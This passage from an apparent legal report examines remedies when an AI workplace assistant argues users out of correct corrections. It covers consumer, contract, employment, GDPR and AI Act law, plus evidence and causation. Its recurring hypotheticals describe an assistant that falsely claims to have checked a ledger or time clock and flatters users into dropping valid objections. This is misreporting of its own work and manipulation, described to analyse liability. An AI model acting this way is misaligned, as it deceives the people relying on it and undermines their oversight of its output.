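Australian law protects business customers much more. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits unconscionable conduct in supplying goods or services, including to a business. Judges may consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the supplier used undue influence, pressure or unfair tactics. The standard is high, and three courteous but wrong replies would probably not meet it. Section 18 is more useful in a dispute about corrections because it prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, whether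 or not the supplier intended to mislead. A business that loses money through a breach of either section can sue for damages.

The Australian government also committed in October 2024 to a general ban on unfair trading practices. It planned to protect consumers first and treated whether to protect small businesses as a separate question, so a firm would need to check whether any new rule in force covers it.

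| Law | Businesses protected | Protection against | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2006/114/EC | All traders | Misleading advertising | Competitors, others with a legitimate interest or an authority, depending on the country |
| Germany, Act against Unfair Competition | Any business customer | Aggressive and misleading practices | Competitors, trade associations, consumer bodies and chambers of commerce |
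| France, Consumer Code | Any business customer | Misleading practices | Authorities; victims can also claim damages |
| Italy, Consumer Code | Microenterprises | Aggressive and other unfair practices | The competition authority |
| US, Section 5 | Small businesses; larger ones less certain | Unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC |
| Massachusetts, chapter 93A, section 11 | Any business that loses money or property | Unfair or deceptive practices | The injured business |
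| New York, General Business Law, section 349 | Any business if the Attorney General acts | Deceptive, unfair or abusive practices | The Attorney General; private claimants only for consumer-oriented deception |
| UK, 2008 regulations | All traders | Misleading advertising | Trading standards and the Competition and Markets Authority |
| Australia, Consumer Law, sections 18 and 21 | Any business | Misleading or unconscionable conduct | The competition regulator or the injured business |

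### What the provider promised

In most of these places, a firm that wants its money back will depend on private law. Misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to enter a contract. If a provider falsely said before the sale that its assistant checks figures against the customer's accounts, the firm may be able to cancel the subscription and claim damages. In English law, the provider can avoid damages by proving that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That would be difficult if customers had already complained that the assistant reported checks it had not done.

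The assistant's replies came after the sale, so they did not lead the firm to subscribe. The firm would have to argue that the provider negligently made a false statement and that the firm reasonably relied on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A workplace provider could reply that Air Canada was describing its own fares, whereas the analyst asked about her firm's revenue. That is a good answer for the revenue total but not for the ledger check, because the provider is better placed than anyone to know what its product did.

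The firm might also rely on a warranty, which is a contractual promise about the product. Enterprise software vendors often promise in their contracts that the service will perform as its documentation describes. If the documentation states that the assistant reads a connected ledger and reports what it finds, the vendor may breach that promise when the assistant claims to have checked the ledger but hasn't. The firm has little to enforce if the documentation states only that the assistant generates text and may be wrong.

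### Accuracy disclaimers and liability caps

Providers' terms generally make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025, for example, required customers to accept, and to tell their own users, that factual statements in its models' output could be false or misleading and needed independent checking. Such a clause is reasonable when the output is a first draft, but less so when a user checks it, finds an error and then abandons her finding because the assistant says it has checked too.

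Liability caps are often the larger obstacle. In 2025 the standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI generally limited liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Standard terms also commonly exclude lost profits and indirect losses. If the firm in the forecast case pays €6,000 a year, such a cap would limit its recovery to 4% of its €150,000 loss. The provider could argue that it owes even less, because the spending on the office was an indirect loss.

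Courts will not always enforce a cap on liability. German courts review standard terms between businesses quite strictly and generally do not let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence. Under English law, many such clauses must be reasonable to be enforceable. But the provider usually chooses the governing law in its terms, and a German customer that accepts another country's law may lose the German protection.

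The provider's state of mind matters more here than under the UCPD. To recover more than a liability cap allows, a firm often has to prove deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, and its best evidence would usually be earlier complaints that the provider ignored.

### Why the Product Liability Directive does not help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

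The firm in the forecast case cannot use the directive, for two reasons. First, only natural persons can claim. Second, they can claim only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, and property damage does not count if the owner used the property exclusively for professional purposes. The firm's loss is purely financial, meaning it did not result from injury or property damage, and according to the directive's preamble, such a loss does not in itself create liability.

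The exclusion sensibly limits providers' liability for financial losses. A faulty brake injures a limited number of people, but a wrong figure can pass from one business to the next and cause losses at each. If businesses could claim for these losses without proving fault, a provider could owe unpredictable sums to companies it had never heard of. Businesses can also allocate financial risks by contract, which an injured passer-by cannot do. The hospital patient who receives ten times the correct dose, unlike the firm, can claim for the injury and the resulting loss of income if a defect in the assistant caused the injury.

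### Whether contract is enough

Businesses can be left to protect themselves by contract, the argument goes, because they can compare suppliers, take advice, buy insurance and pay more for stronger promises. A bank that uses an assistant for credit decisions may want a high liability cap, while a florist who uses one for newsletters may prefer a low price. If the law made providers insure every customer against bad forecasts, the florist would help pay for the bank's protection. Clear caps also help small providers enter the market.

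Small firms accept standard terms online instead of negotiating, and a 40-person firm is unlikely to persuade a large provider to change a liability clause. Rosenbaum quotes Corpay's training material, which described typical customers as short on time and often away from a computer. Corpay's terms were so hard to read that its employees had a more readable version. When IFC claimed businesses could fend for themselves, Cole called this "commercial Darwinism" and said the choice belonged to Congress.

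Small firms' weak bargaining position does not justify treating them all as consumers. An accountant who buys accounting software may understand it better than the person selling it. Size limits also produce odd results. For example, an Italian firm can lose protection against aggressive practices when it hires its tenth employee.

Even a large business can't easily find out before signing a contract how an assistant will behave when staff object to its answers, though it can negotiate over a known error rate. The provider can test this behavior much more easily. That is the strongest reason not to leave disputes about corrections to contract alone. Contract is a reasonable way to deal with ordinary mistakes, but a rule against false claims about what an assistant has checked would protect businesses of any size without making providers guarantee every forecast.

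### The forecast case

The firm's options depend heavily on where it is based. In Germany, it could ask a trade association to seek an order, but it could not get damages under the Act against Unfair Competition. In Italy, the rule on aggressive practices would not protect it because it has too many employees. In France, it could complain about the false report, but it would have to connect the report with a decision that the law covers. A similar firm in Boston could sue under section 11 if enough of the conduct took place in Massachusetts. A firm in Sydney would have the best statutory claim, because section 18 does not require it to be a consumer or to prove an intention to mislead.

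Wherever it sues, the firm has to explain why the loss was not its own fault. Its analyst had found the right total, and the managing director committed €150,000 without asking how she had reached the forecast. A court might therefore reduce the damages. The firm could answer that the analyst checked the output, as the provider's terms required, and gave up her finding only after the product gave her a false report about its own work.

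On the original facts, the contract claim is weak. The firm has no evidence of a false sales promise or of earlier complaints, and the cap probably limits any recovery to a year's fees. The claim would be much stronger if the provider had sold the assistant as a tool that checks the ledger and had known that it often invented those checks. The firm could then argue misrepresentation and gross negligence, with a realistic chance of recovering more than the €6,000.

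## When the user is an employee

The assistant persuaded the analyst in the forecast case, but she has no contract with the provider to rely on. Her firm does, because it bought the assistant, and it also bore the loss. The analyst lost no money, but the firm may blame her for passing on an error she had already found.

Most manipulation laws work best when the same person is influenced, makes the decision and suffers the harm, as a shopper does. At work, these are often different people. Suppose an assistant at an accountancy practice talks a junior accountant out of a correct tax figure. The client overpays, the practice has to compensate them, and the junior gets a written warning. She could hardly sue the assistant's provider over a warning, so she depends mainly on employment law, most of which predates such assistants.

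### Whether an employee can be a consumer

Under EU consumer law, whether someone is a consumer depends on the purpose for which they act, so an employee can be a consumer even when dealing with her own employer. In *Pouvin Dijoux* (C-590/17, 2019), the French electricity company EDF had lent an employee and his wife money for a home. The loan ended automatically when he left the company, and EDF demanded repayment. According to Mondaq's *Henri Pouvin And Marie Dijoux v Electricite de France*, EDF argued that this was purely an employment relationship, so the EU directive on unfair contract terms did not apply. A French appeal court agreed, holding that EDF had granted the loan only as an employer.

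The Court of Justice disagreed. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, it held that the couple were consumers because they borrowed for private purposes, and that EDF was a supplier even though lending was not its main activity. Private Law Theory (2019) calls this a broad interpretation of both terms.

The ruling could help an employee whose company offers staff loans through an assistant that misstates the interest rate. It does not help the analyst, because she used the assistant to prepare the firm's forecast, which is a professional purpose under any interpretation.

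The German definition of a consumer is broader and can include employees. Section 13 of the Civil Code excludes people who act mainly for a business or a self-employed profession, but it does not mention employment. Since 2005, the Federal Labour Court has therefore treated employees as consumers when they sign employment contracts, which lets courts review the employer's standard terms more strictly. Germany's Act against Unfair Competition uses the same definition, but a German analyst would probably fail if she argued that this makes her a consumer when she uses an assistant at work. The Act implements the UCPD, whose definition excludes professional purposes without limiting this to the self-employed, and the analyst made no decision about buying or keeping the assistant.

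The Federal Labour Court has also refused to give employees every consumer right. In a 2019 case, a cleaner had signed an agreement in her own home to end her employment while, by her account, she was ill. The court held that she could not revoke it as a consumer can revoke a doorstep sale. But it also held that an employer must negotiate such agreements fairly and must not create or exploit psychological pressure that makes a free and considered decision much harder. This duty is close to the doctrine in *Odorizzi*. It could apply if an employer used an assistant to press someone into resigning, but not if the assistant argued with an employee about a spreadsheet.

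### American definitions

The manipulation ban in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects any "person". It therefore protects employees, even though the Act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. But the ban covers only AI systems that someone develops or deploys with the aim of encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime, and a wrong forecast involves none of these.

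California's privacy law, by contrast, treats any resident as a consumer, and since 2023 employees have had the same rights over their personal data as customers. They can ask a business to correct inaccurate data about them, such as their recorded pay and hours, and the state's dark-pattern rules apply to these requests. The law mainly covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or large amounts of personal data, so a 40-person firm might well be exempt.

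The FTC has used Section 5 to protect workers mostly when a company misled them about money. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay more than $61.7 million to settle the FTC's allegation that it had kept part of the tips customers gave its Flex delivery drivers. In February 2025 the FTC's chairman set up a task force on deceptive, unfair and anticompetitive practices in labour markets. A worker could cite this record if an assistant misled her about her earnings, but it would be of little use to the analyst, whose pay did not change.

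### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), it does not require significant harm. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025) interprets "workplace" broadly to include home offices, video meetings and job interviews. Under this guidance, the ban protects employees and others in a similarly subordinate position, but not customers or visitors.

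The ban rarely applies to disputes over corrections because it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's tone of voice or facial expression. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says the ban does not cover the analysis of written text. An assistant may therefore detect irritation in the analyst's typed objections and flatter her in response without breaking this rule.

A voice assistant could break the ban on inferring employees' emotions. For example, the analyst might raise her objection aloud, and the assistant might conclude from her hesitant voice that she is embarrassed and repeat its claim more firmly. Embarrassment is on the Danish agency's list of emotions, but tiredness is not, because the agency treats it as a physical state. An assistant that recognised only that she was tired, and argued for longer as a result, would probably fall outside the ban. That result is odd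 if the concern is manipulation, but legislators had other reasons for the ban, namely that such systems are unreliable and employees are in a weak position to refuse them.

### When a workplace assistant is high-risk

The AI Act's most detailed workplace duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists two groups of these systems for employment. The first is intended for recruiting or selecting people. The second is intended for decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance.

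A general office assistant is usually neither. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A forecasting assistant helps the analyst do her job and does not evaluate her. Its classification could change if the provider added a dashboard that ranked employees by how often they disputed its answers and marketed it as a way to measure their performance. An employer that turned a general assistant into a tool for choosing whom to promote could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

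Two of the high-risk duties are directly relevant to corrections. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

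Article 14 is an imperfect fit for an assistant that argues against correction. Automation bias usually means that someone fails to check, but the analyst did check, found the error and then gave up her finding. A provider would also say that she was able to reverse the output, since she could have changed the total herself at any time. The stronger argument is that this ability isn't enough, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. An overseer has less reason to override a high-risk system that falsely tells her it has already done the check she was about to do, even if she still can.

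Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It does not require employers to describe how the system responds to objections. Duties to inform or consult workers under other EU or national laws still apply, including for systems that are not high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that this group includes employment systems. Even then, a system whose type and model was lawfully on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers update assistants often, so the exemption may not last long.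 But they could dispute whether a new underlying language model is a significant change if the rest of the product stays the same.

### Training staff to use AI

The AI literacy duty already applies, and it covers ordinary assistants. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, considering what staff know and how they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission wanted to remove the duty on companies, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form.

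In the forecast case, sensible training would have covered the risk that an assistant reports checks it has not made. One slide might have been enough to prompt the analyst to check the ledger. But Article 4 does not specify what the training must contain, and a firm that taught its staff only how to write good prompts could plausibly claim to have complied. Lewis Silkin advises employers to document their training without certifying each employee's competence. Those documents could later matter to an employee accused of carelessness, because they record what the firm told her.

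Article 2(11) of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows EU countries' laws and collective agreements to protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. For example, a union and an employer could agree that an employee may refer any disputed AI answer to a colleague without penalty.

### "Undue pressure" in platform work

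The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), regulates companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Article 12(3) forbids them to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers". Article 12(4) extends the rule to other automated systems that make or support decisions affecting these workers in any way.

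A worker who relied on this rule would not need to show a transactional decision, significant harm or an intention to manipulate. The directive also leaves "undue pressure" undefined, so the term could be read broadly. However, the rule appears in an article on safety and health, which then forbids uses that "otherwise" endanger workers' physical or mental health. The word "otherwise" suggests that undue pressure means the kind that harms health, such as delivery times so short that a courier has to ride dangerously. Legislators probably did not intend the rule to cover three polite messages containing a false statement, although they might have intended it to cover months of fruitless arguments with an app about pay.

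The directive would not protect the analyst in any case. It applies to digital labour platforms, whose service must involve organising work that individuals do for payment at a customer's request. Her firm is an ordinary employer that uses software. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that the model has spread from delivery to care work and translation. A translator who gets her assignments through such a platform could be covered, while an office translator using the same assistant is not.

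Many platform workers cannot yet rely on these rules either. The deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all the others had missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the subject tags on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). In the other 23 countries, a worker generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. Courts there must still, as far as they can, interpret existing national law in line with the directive, and a worker who loses out can sometimes claim compensation from the state.

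### Stress, health and works councils

Ordinary employers have a more general duty to protect health. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, they must assess risks in every aspect of the job and prevent them where they can. Some national laws explicitly include mental strain, as Germany's has since 2013. An employer that knows its staff spend hours arguing with an assistant before every deadline should include this in its risk assessment.

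*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes a related problem, in which employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes workers efficient, while the workers spend much of their time checking and correcting unreliable results. An analyst with a quota of ten forecasts a day has a good reason to accept the assistant's second or third answer. Health and safety law can apply to the quota, but it does not make the forecast more accurate, and one frustrating conversation is unlikely to count as a health risk.

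German works councils have stronger rights. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the employer must also inform the works council about planned uses of AI in work processes, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one.

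An assistant on a company account usually meets the monitoring condition, because the employer can see who wrote what. An assistant on a private account may not meet it. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, since the company could not see what they did there. The firm in the forecast case uses a company account, so if it were in Germany and had a works council, it would probably have needed an agreement with the council before the analyst started using the assistant.

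This right covers monitoring, not the quality of the assistant's arguments. A works council cannot compel a provider to retrain its model, but it can use its position to negotiate over staff concerns, such as whether managers may read the transcripts to look for mistakes. A firm needs only five employees to elect a works council, so a firm of 40 can have one, but many small firms do not.

### EU plans on algorithmic management

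The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may extend some of the platform rules to ordinary workplaces. Its consultation with unions and employers ended on 28 September 2026. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions, excessive monitoring and psychosocial hazards among the subjects. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December. That would produce only a proposal, which Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate.

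The content of the EU's Quality Jobs Act is still uncertain. Pape's July 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act*, notes that the Commission may not propose new measures in every area it has considered. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* adds that the Commission had not decided between a single directive and several laws.

Researchers have asked for rules that would help in some disputes over corrections. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to workers' autonomy before introducing a system, to suspend harmful systems, and to remain responsible when an outside company supplies the software. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) also finds gaps in the existing rules and sets out eight policy options, starting with a ban on certain kinds of monitoring.

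These proposals concern AI that manages workers by allocating shifts, measuring output or recommending discipline. An assistant that produces a forecast for an analyst does not manage her, so the Quality Jobs Act would do little to help her unless legislators define algorithmic management unusually broadly. It could help an employee much more in a dispute with her employer's HR assistant.

### An HR assistant that defends a wrong payslip

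Suppose a care worker at a nursing home notices that her payslip leaves out six hours of approved overtime, worth €120. Her employer has replaced its payroll helpdesk with an AI assistant, so she writes to the assistant. It praises her for keeping track of her hours and tells her that it has compared the payslip with the time clock and that the two match. It has not compared them. She replies that she must have miscounted. If this happened every month, she would lose €1,440 a year.

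The conversation closely resembles the one in the forecast case, but the care worker has much better legal protection. Her employer owes her the wages whatever the assistant told her, so she only has to prove that she worked the hours, not that the assistant manipulated her. A message from her saying that she must have miscounted would rarely waive her claim, and in Germany an employee can waive the statutory minimum wage only in a court settlement.

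The false report could still harm her by making her miss a deadline. German employment contracts often require employees to raise pay claims within a few months. If she missed the deadline because she believed the assistant, she could argue that the employer would be acting in bad faith by relying on the deadline. She would need a record of the conversation as evidence, and she would have to explain why she did not check the time clock herself.

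Data protection law gives her a second route. Her hours and pay are personal data, and Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. Her employer must make it easier for her to use that right, and generally has to respond within a month. An assistant that talks her out of asking obstructs her use of the right, and the employer remains responsible even if an outside provider runs the assistant on its behalf. The Court of Justice held in *CCOO v Deutsche Bank* (2019) that EU countries must require employers to have an objective, reliable and accessible system for recording daily working time, so there should be a record to compare with the payslip.

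If she worked through a platform in a country that has implemented the Platform Work Directive, she could also use Article 11 of that directive. A platform that refuses to pay for work must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She could ask for a review, and the platform would have to answer in writing within two weeks. If the refusal infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate her.

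| | Forecasting assistant | HR assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses money | The firm | The employee |
| Who owes the user a correct answer | Nobody, beyond what the provider promised the firm | The employer, which owes her the wages |
| Legal right to a correction | None | Wage claim; Article 16 of the GDPR |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Usually not | Possibly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Ban on manipulative techniques | The firm's loss probably does not count | Her loss counts, but €120 is seldom significant |
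| Who gains from the error | Nobody directly | The employer |

The AI Act would add only limited protection, because the HR assistant may not count as high-risk. If it only explains payslips, its provider can argue that it is not intended for decisions about terms of work. That argument is weaker if the assistant decides which complaints go to a human.

The assistant may also be right. If the worker's contract pays overtime only when a manager approves it in advance, and nobody approved these hours, the assistant should tell her so and keep its answer. A good reply would include the rule, the entries in the record and who can review them.

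She may not use these rights. Few people sue their employer over €120, and someone on a temporary contract may prefer not to complain. Unions, works councils and labour inspectors can help by finding the same error on many payslips.

### Who takes the blame

When an assistant persuades an employee to pass on an error, her employer can claim the loss from her or discipline her.

Many European countries limit when an employer can recover losses from an employee. French employees are generally liable to their employer only if they intended to harm it. Under rules developed by the German courts, an employee pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss for ordinary negligence, and normally bears all of it for intent or gross negligence, although a court may reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to her pay. The employer has to prove that she was at fault. These rules rest on the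 idea that a business chooses how to organise its work and profits from it, so it should bear most of the risk of ordinary mistakes.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make a similar argument about machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They conclude that those who design, manufacture and deploy such technology should be accountable, not the workers. The argument is strongest where the worker could do nothing. An analyst who could open the ledger with one click had more control than the driver, so it would be hard to excuse every employee who accepts a wrong answer. But the firm had more control than the analyst over which assistant she used,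 what training she received and who reviewed her forecasts.

### The analyst's position

The firm has some grounds for complaint, because the analyst did not open the ledger or tell the managing director that she had disputed the figure. A short note with the forecast, saying that one contract might appear twice, would probably have prevented the loss.

Her defence is better. She can point out, as the firm could in a claim against the provider, that she gave up her finding only after a false report. She can add that her employer chose the tool and that the managing director never asked her about the figure. A German court would probably call her mistake slight or ordinary negligence. If she earned €4,500 a month, the loss would equal about 33 months of her pay, which is a strong reason to keep any share she owes small. In France, she would almost certainly owe nothing.

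Discipline is the more realistic danger. A written warning is easy for the firm to give, and courts do not usually require an employer to prove a loss first. In Germany, dismissal for a single mistake would be difficult to justify. A firm of this size normally has to warn an employee first if she has worked there for more than six months, and if it has a works council, it must hear the council before any dismissal. In most American states, the firm could dismiss her without giving a reason.

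The firm's own conduct would matter in such a dispute. If it had trained staff never to rely on an assistant's report of what it had checked, the employee ignored a clear instruction. If it had told them only that the new assistant was fast and accurate, a disciplinary warning would look unfair. A manager who had earlier criticised her for wasting time on corrections would have especially weak grounds for punishing her for dropping one.

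EU law gives more direct protection to some people who oversee AI. Under Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive, the people a platform appoints to oversee its automated systems must have the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. The analyst has no equivalent protection, since reviewing an assistant's output is simply part of her work. Even a similar rule for office staff might not have helped her, because it would protect an employee whose manager objected to her overriding the assistant, and the analyst is in trouble for not overriding it.

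She has some protection if she reports the assistant. The EU's whistleblower rules cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. The firm may not retaliate against her for telling the authorities about false ledger checks if she had reasonable grounds to believe that they broke the Act, even if she was wrong about the law. The firm could still discipline her for sending the forecast, provided that her report was not the real reason.

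## Proving a case, with four worked examples

The analyst's defence against her employer and the firm's claim against the provider depend on the same few messages. Whoever brings a case must show what the assistant wrote, that the user's correction was right, that the replies changed her mind, and that this led to the loss. The user or her employer can usually prove that the correction was right. The provider holds much of the other evidence and may not keep it for long.

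### The evidence and who has it

A full, timestamped export of the conversation is better evidence than screenshots, which may leave out an earlier message. The user's first correction is often the most valuable line, because she wrote it before the assistant had argued with her. It proves that she had found the error if it states what was wrong, as in "The contract appears twice, so the total is €1.2 million", rather than only expressing doubt, as in "Are you sure about this?"

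| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, with times | User, employer and provider | The correction, each reply and the withdrawal |
| The contract, time record, prescription or other source document | User or employer | That the correction was right |
| System instructions, the text an assistant receives before a conversation starts | Provider, and the employer if it added its own | Whether someone told the assistant to resist corrections |
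| Model version and settings | Provider | Which model an expert should test |
| Records of the files the assistant opened | Provider, sometimes the employer | Whether it made the check it reported |
| Earlier complaints and test results | Provider | What the provider knew |

Proof that the user's correction was right should come from outside the conversation. An assistant's later admission that the user was right is weak evidence, since assistants also abandon correct answers when users object.

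In the forecast case, the firm may be able to disprove the assistant's claim that it checked the ledger without the provider's help. Accounting software commonly records when a person or a connected program opens a ledger. If the record for that afternoon shows no access, the claim was probably false. But if the analyst had uploaded a copy of the ledger to the conversation, the assistant could have checked that copy without the accounting software recording it. Only the provider's records would then show whether it did.

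### How the evidence disappears

Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally removed a conversation from their systems within about 30 days after a user deleted it. Many business customers can set their own retention period, and some keep conversations only briefly to protect confidential data. Suppose the firm keeps them for 90 days. If the analyst prepared the forecast in November and the firm noticed the missing revenue in June, the conversation would have been deleted about four months earlier.

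In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers. An analyst who suspects a problem has no such order, so she should export the conversation at once if her employer's rules allow it, and her firm should ask the provider in writing to preserve the logs, system instructions and model version. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which may include her messages, but the company holding the data generally has a month to respond.

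The AI Act will help only with high-risk systems. From December 2027, employers that use them must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. A general office assistant is seldom high-risk, so its logs may be deleted sooner.

Models change even faster than retention policies. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model too eager to agree with users. Anyone who complained about that version in June could not have tested it in ChatGPT. A provider can also withdraw an assistant that is too stubborn before anyone tests it. If the provider then tests its current model and finds no false reports, that proves little about the version the analyst used.

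Even the right version of the assistant may answer differently each time. An expert would repeat the exchange many times, with the original system instructions and files, and count how often the assistant claims to have made a check that it didn't make. If this happened in 60 of 200 runs, the provider would struggle to argue that the analyst's experience was rare. The original conversation would still be evidence that it happened once, even if none of the runs reproduced it.

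### Who has to prove what

The person who complains normally has to prove the case, although under consumer law authorities can require a trader to back up its factual claims. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, recommends in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) requiring businesses to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory also favours reversing the burden of proof, because unfair practices may be hidden in the architecture of a digital service. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the European Commission consulted on a narrower reversal, for cases where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the information they need.

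That narrower version suits disputes about corrections. Only the provider can easily show whether its assistant opened a file, so it makes sense to ask the provider for the record. Presuming that the user's correction was right makes less sense, since she has the contract or payslip and the provider does not.

A public authority can get more evidence than a private claimant can. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* lists access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code among these authorities' powers. An injured firm does not automatically receive what an authority finds, but a published decision could help it sue.

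### Whether the defence changed the user's mind

The following numbers are invented. A researcher gives 200 people a forecast with an error in it, and all of them correct it. She randomly assigns them to two groups of 100. In the first group, the assistant defends its figure with extra tables, praise and a false claim that the figure was checked. In the second, it neutrally repeats the figure once without arguing. 40 people in the first group abandon their correction, compared with 10 in the second.

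If the groups are alike, about ten of the 40 people who gave way in the first group would also have done so after a neutral reply. The defence therefore accounts for the other 30, or 75%.

This calculation needs several assumptions:

- **The groups are comparable.** Random assignment makes this likely. The consultant study had no control group.
- **The experiment resembles the real episode.** The model, the task and the users' expertise should be similar. Volunteers with nothing to lose may give way more easily than an analyst whose job depends on the figure.
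- **Chance does not explain the difference.** With 100 people in each group, a standard 95% margin of error puts the true difference between about 19 and 41 people per hundred. With only 20 in each group and the same proportions, the range would be about 5 to 55.
- **The defence did not make anyone more stubborn.** Suppose four people would have accepted the neutral reply but held firm because the praise annoyed them. Only six people would then have given way in either group, and the defence would account for 34 of the 40. If this assumption is wrong, 30 is therefore too low.

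The result also depends on what the researcher compares the defence with. If she removed only the false report and 32 people still gave way, that report would account for 8 of the 40, and the tables and praise would account for most of the defence's effect. A claimant who complains of a false statement needs this second comparison. The provider could fairly object to the larger figure of 30, because it includes the effect of accurate tables and harmless compliments.

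### Why a court may want evidence about the individual

In English and American civil cases, a claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not, and a figure of 75% seems to meet that standard. Some American courts have reasoned this way about toxic substances, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. In the invented experiment, the defence quadruples the risk of giving way. But in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case, several justices of the UK Supreme Court warned against relying on statistics alone to decide what caused one person's illness. German judges must generally be personally convinced of a disputed fact, so a one-in-four doubt may be too much.

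The experiment cannot show whether the analyst is one of the 30 or one of the 10. The order of her messages can help, because she gave way only after the assistant reported checking the ledger. A colleague might also remember her saying that the assistant had checked it. But the provider might find that she had accepted nearly every disputed answer that month, or that she was in a hurry to catch a train.

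The firm must also prove that the wrong forecast led to the spending. Suppose a judge thinks it 75% likely that the assistant's defence caused the analyst's withdrawal, and 60% likely that the managing director would have held back the spending if the forecast had been €1.2 million. If the two points are independent, the chance that both are true is 45%. Courts usually decide each point separately, so the firm might still win, but board minutes showing that the office was conditional on revenue of €1.3 million would put the second point almost beyond dispute.

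Group evidence is more useful to a public authority. In its guidelines on the AI Act's manipulation ban, the European Commission says that authorities may assess causation using scientific knowledge and information about a system's real-life effects on people (paragraph 84). It adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in whose favour (paragraph 94). An authority might reasonably hold missing records against a provider that chose not to keep them, though a court would probably want further evidence before upholding a large fine.

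### Complaints under the AI Act

Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain under Article 85. The complainant need not be the victim, so a union or a rival provider could also complain. The authority must take complaints into account, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, but the article does not guarantee an investigation or compensation.

Which authority handles a complaint depends on who made the model. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the bans when an assistant's provider also supplies the underlying model. National authorities handle most other assistants. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that companies in the same corporate group count as one provider for this purpose. A complaint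 about an assistant that a small software company built on someone else's model would therefore go to a national authority.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* asks for the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of it in any official EU language. Complainants can attach documents, most obviously a record of the conversation. If they choose the wrong authority, the AI Office will tell them and may refer the complaint with their consent.

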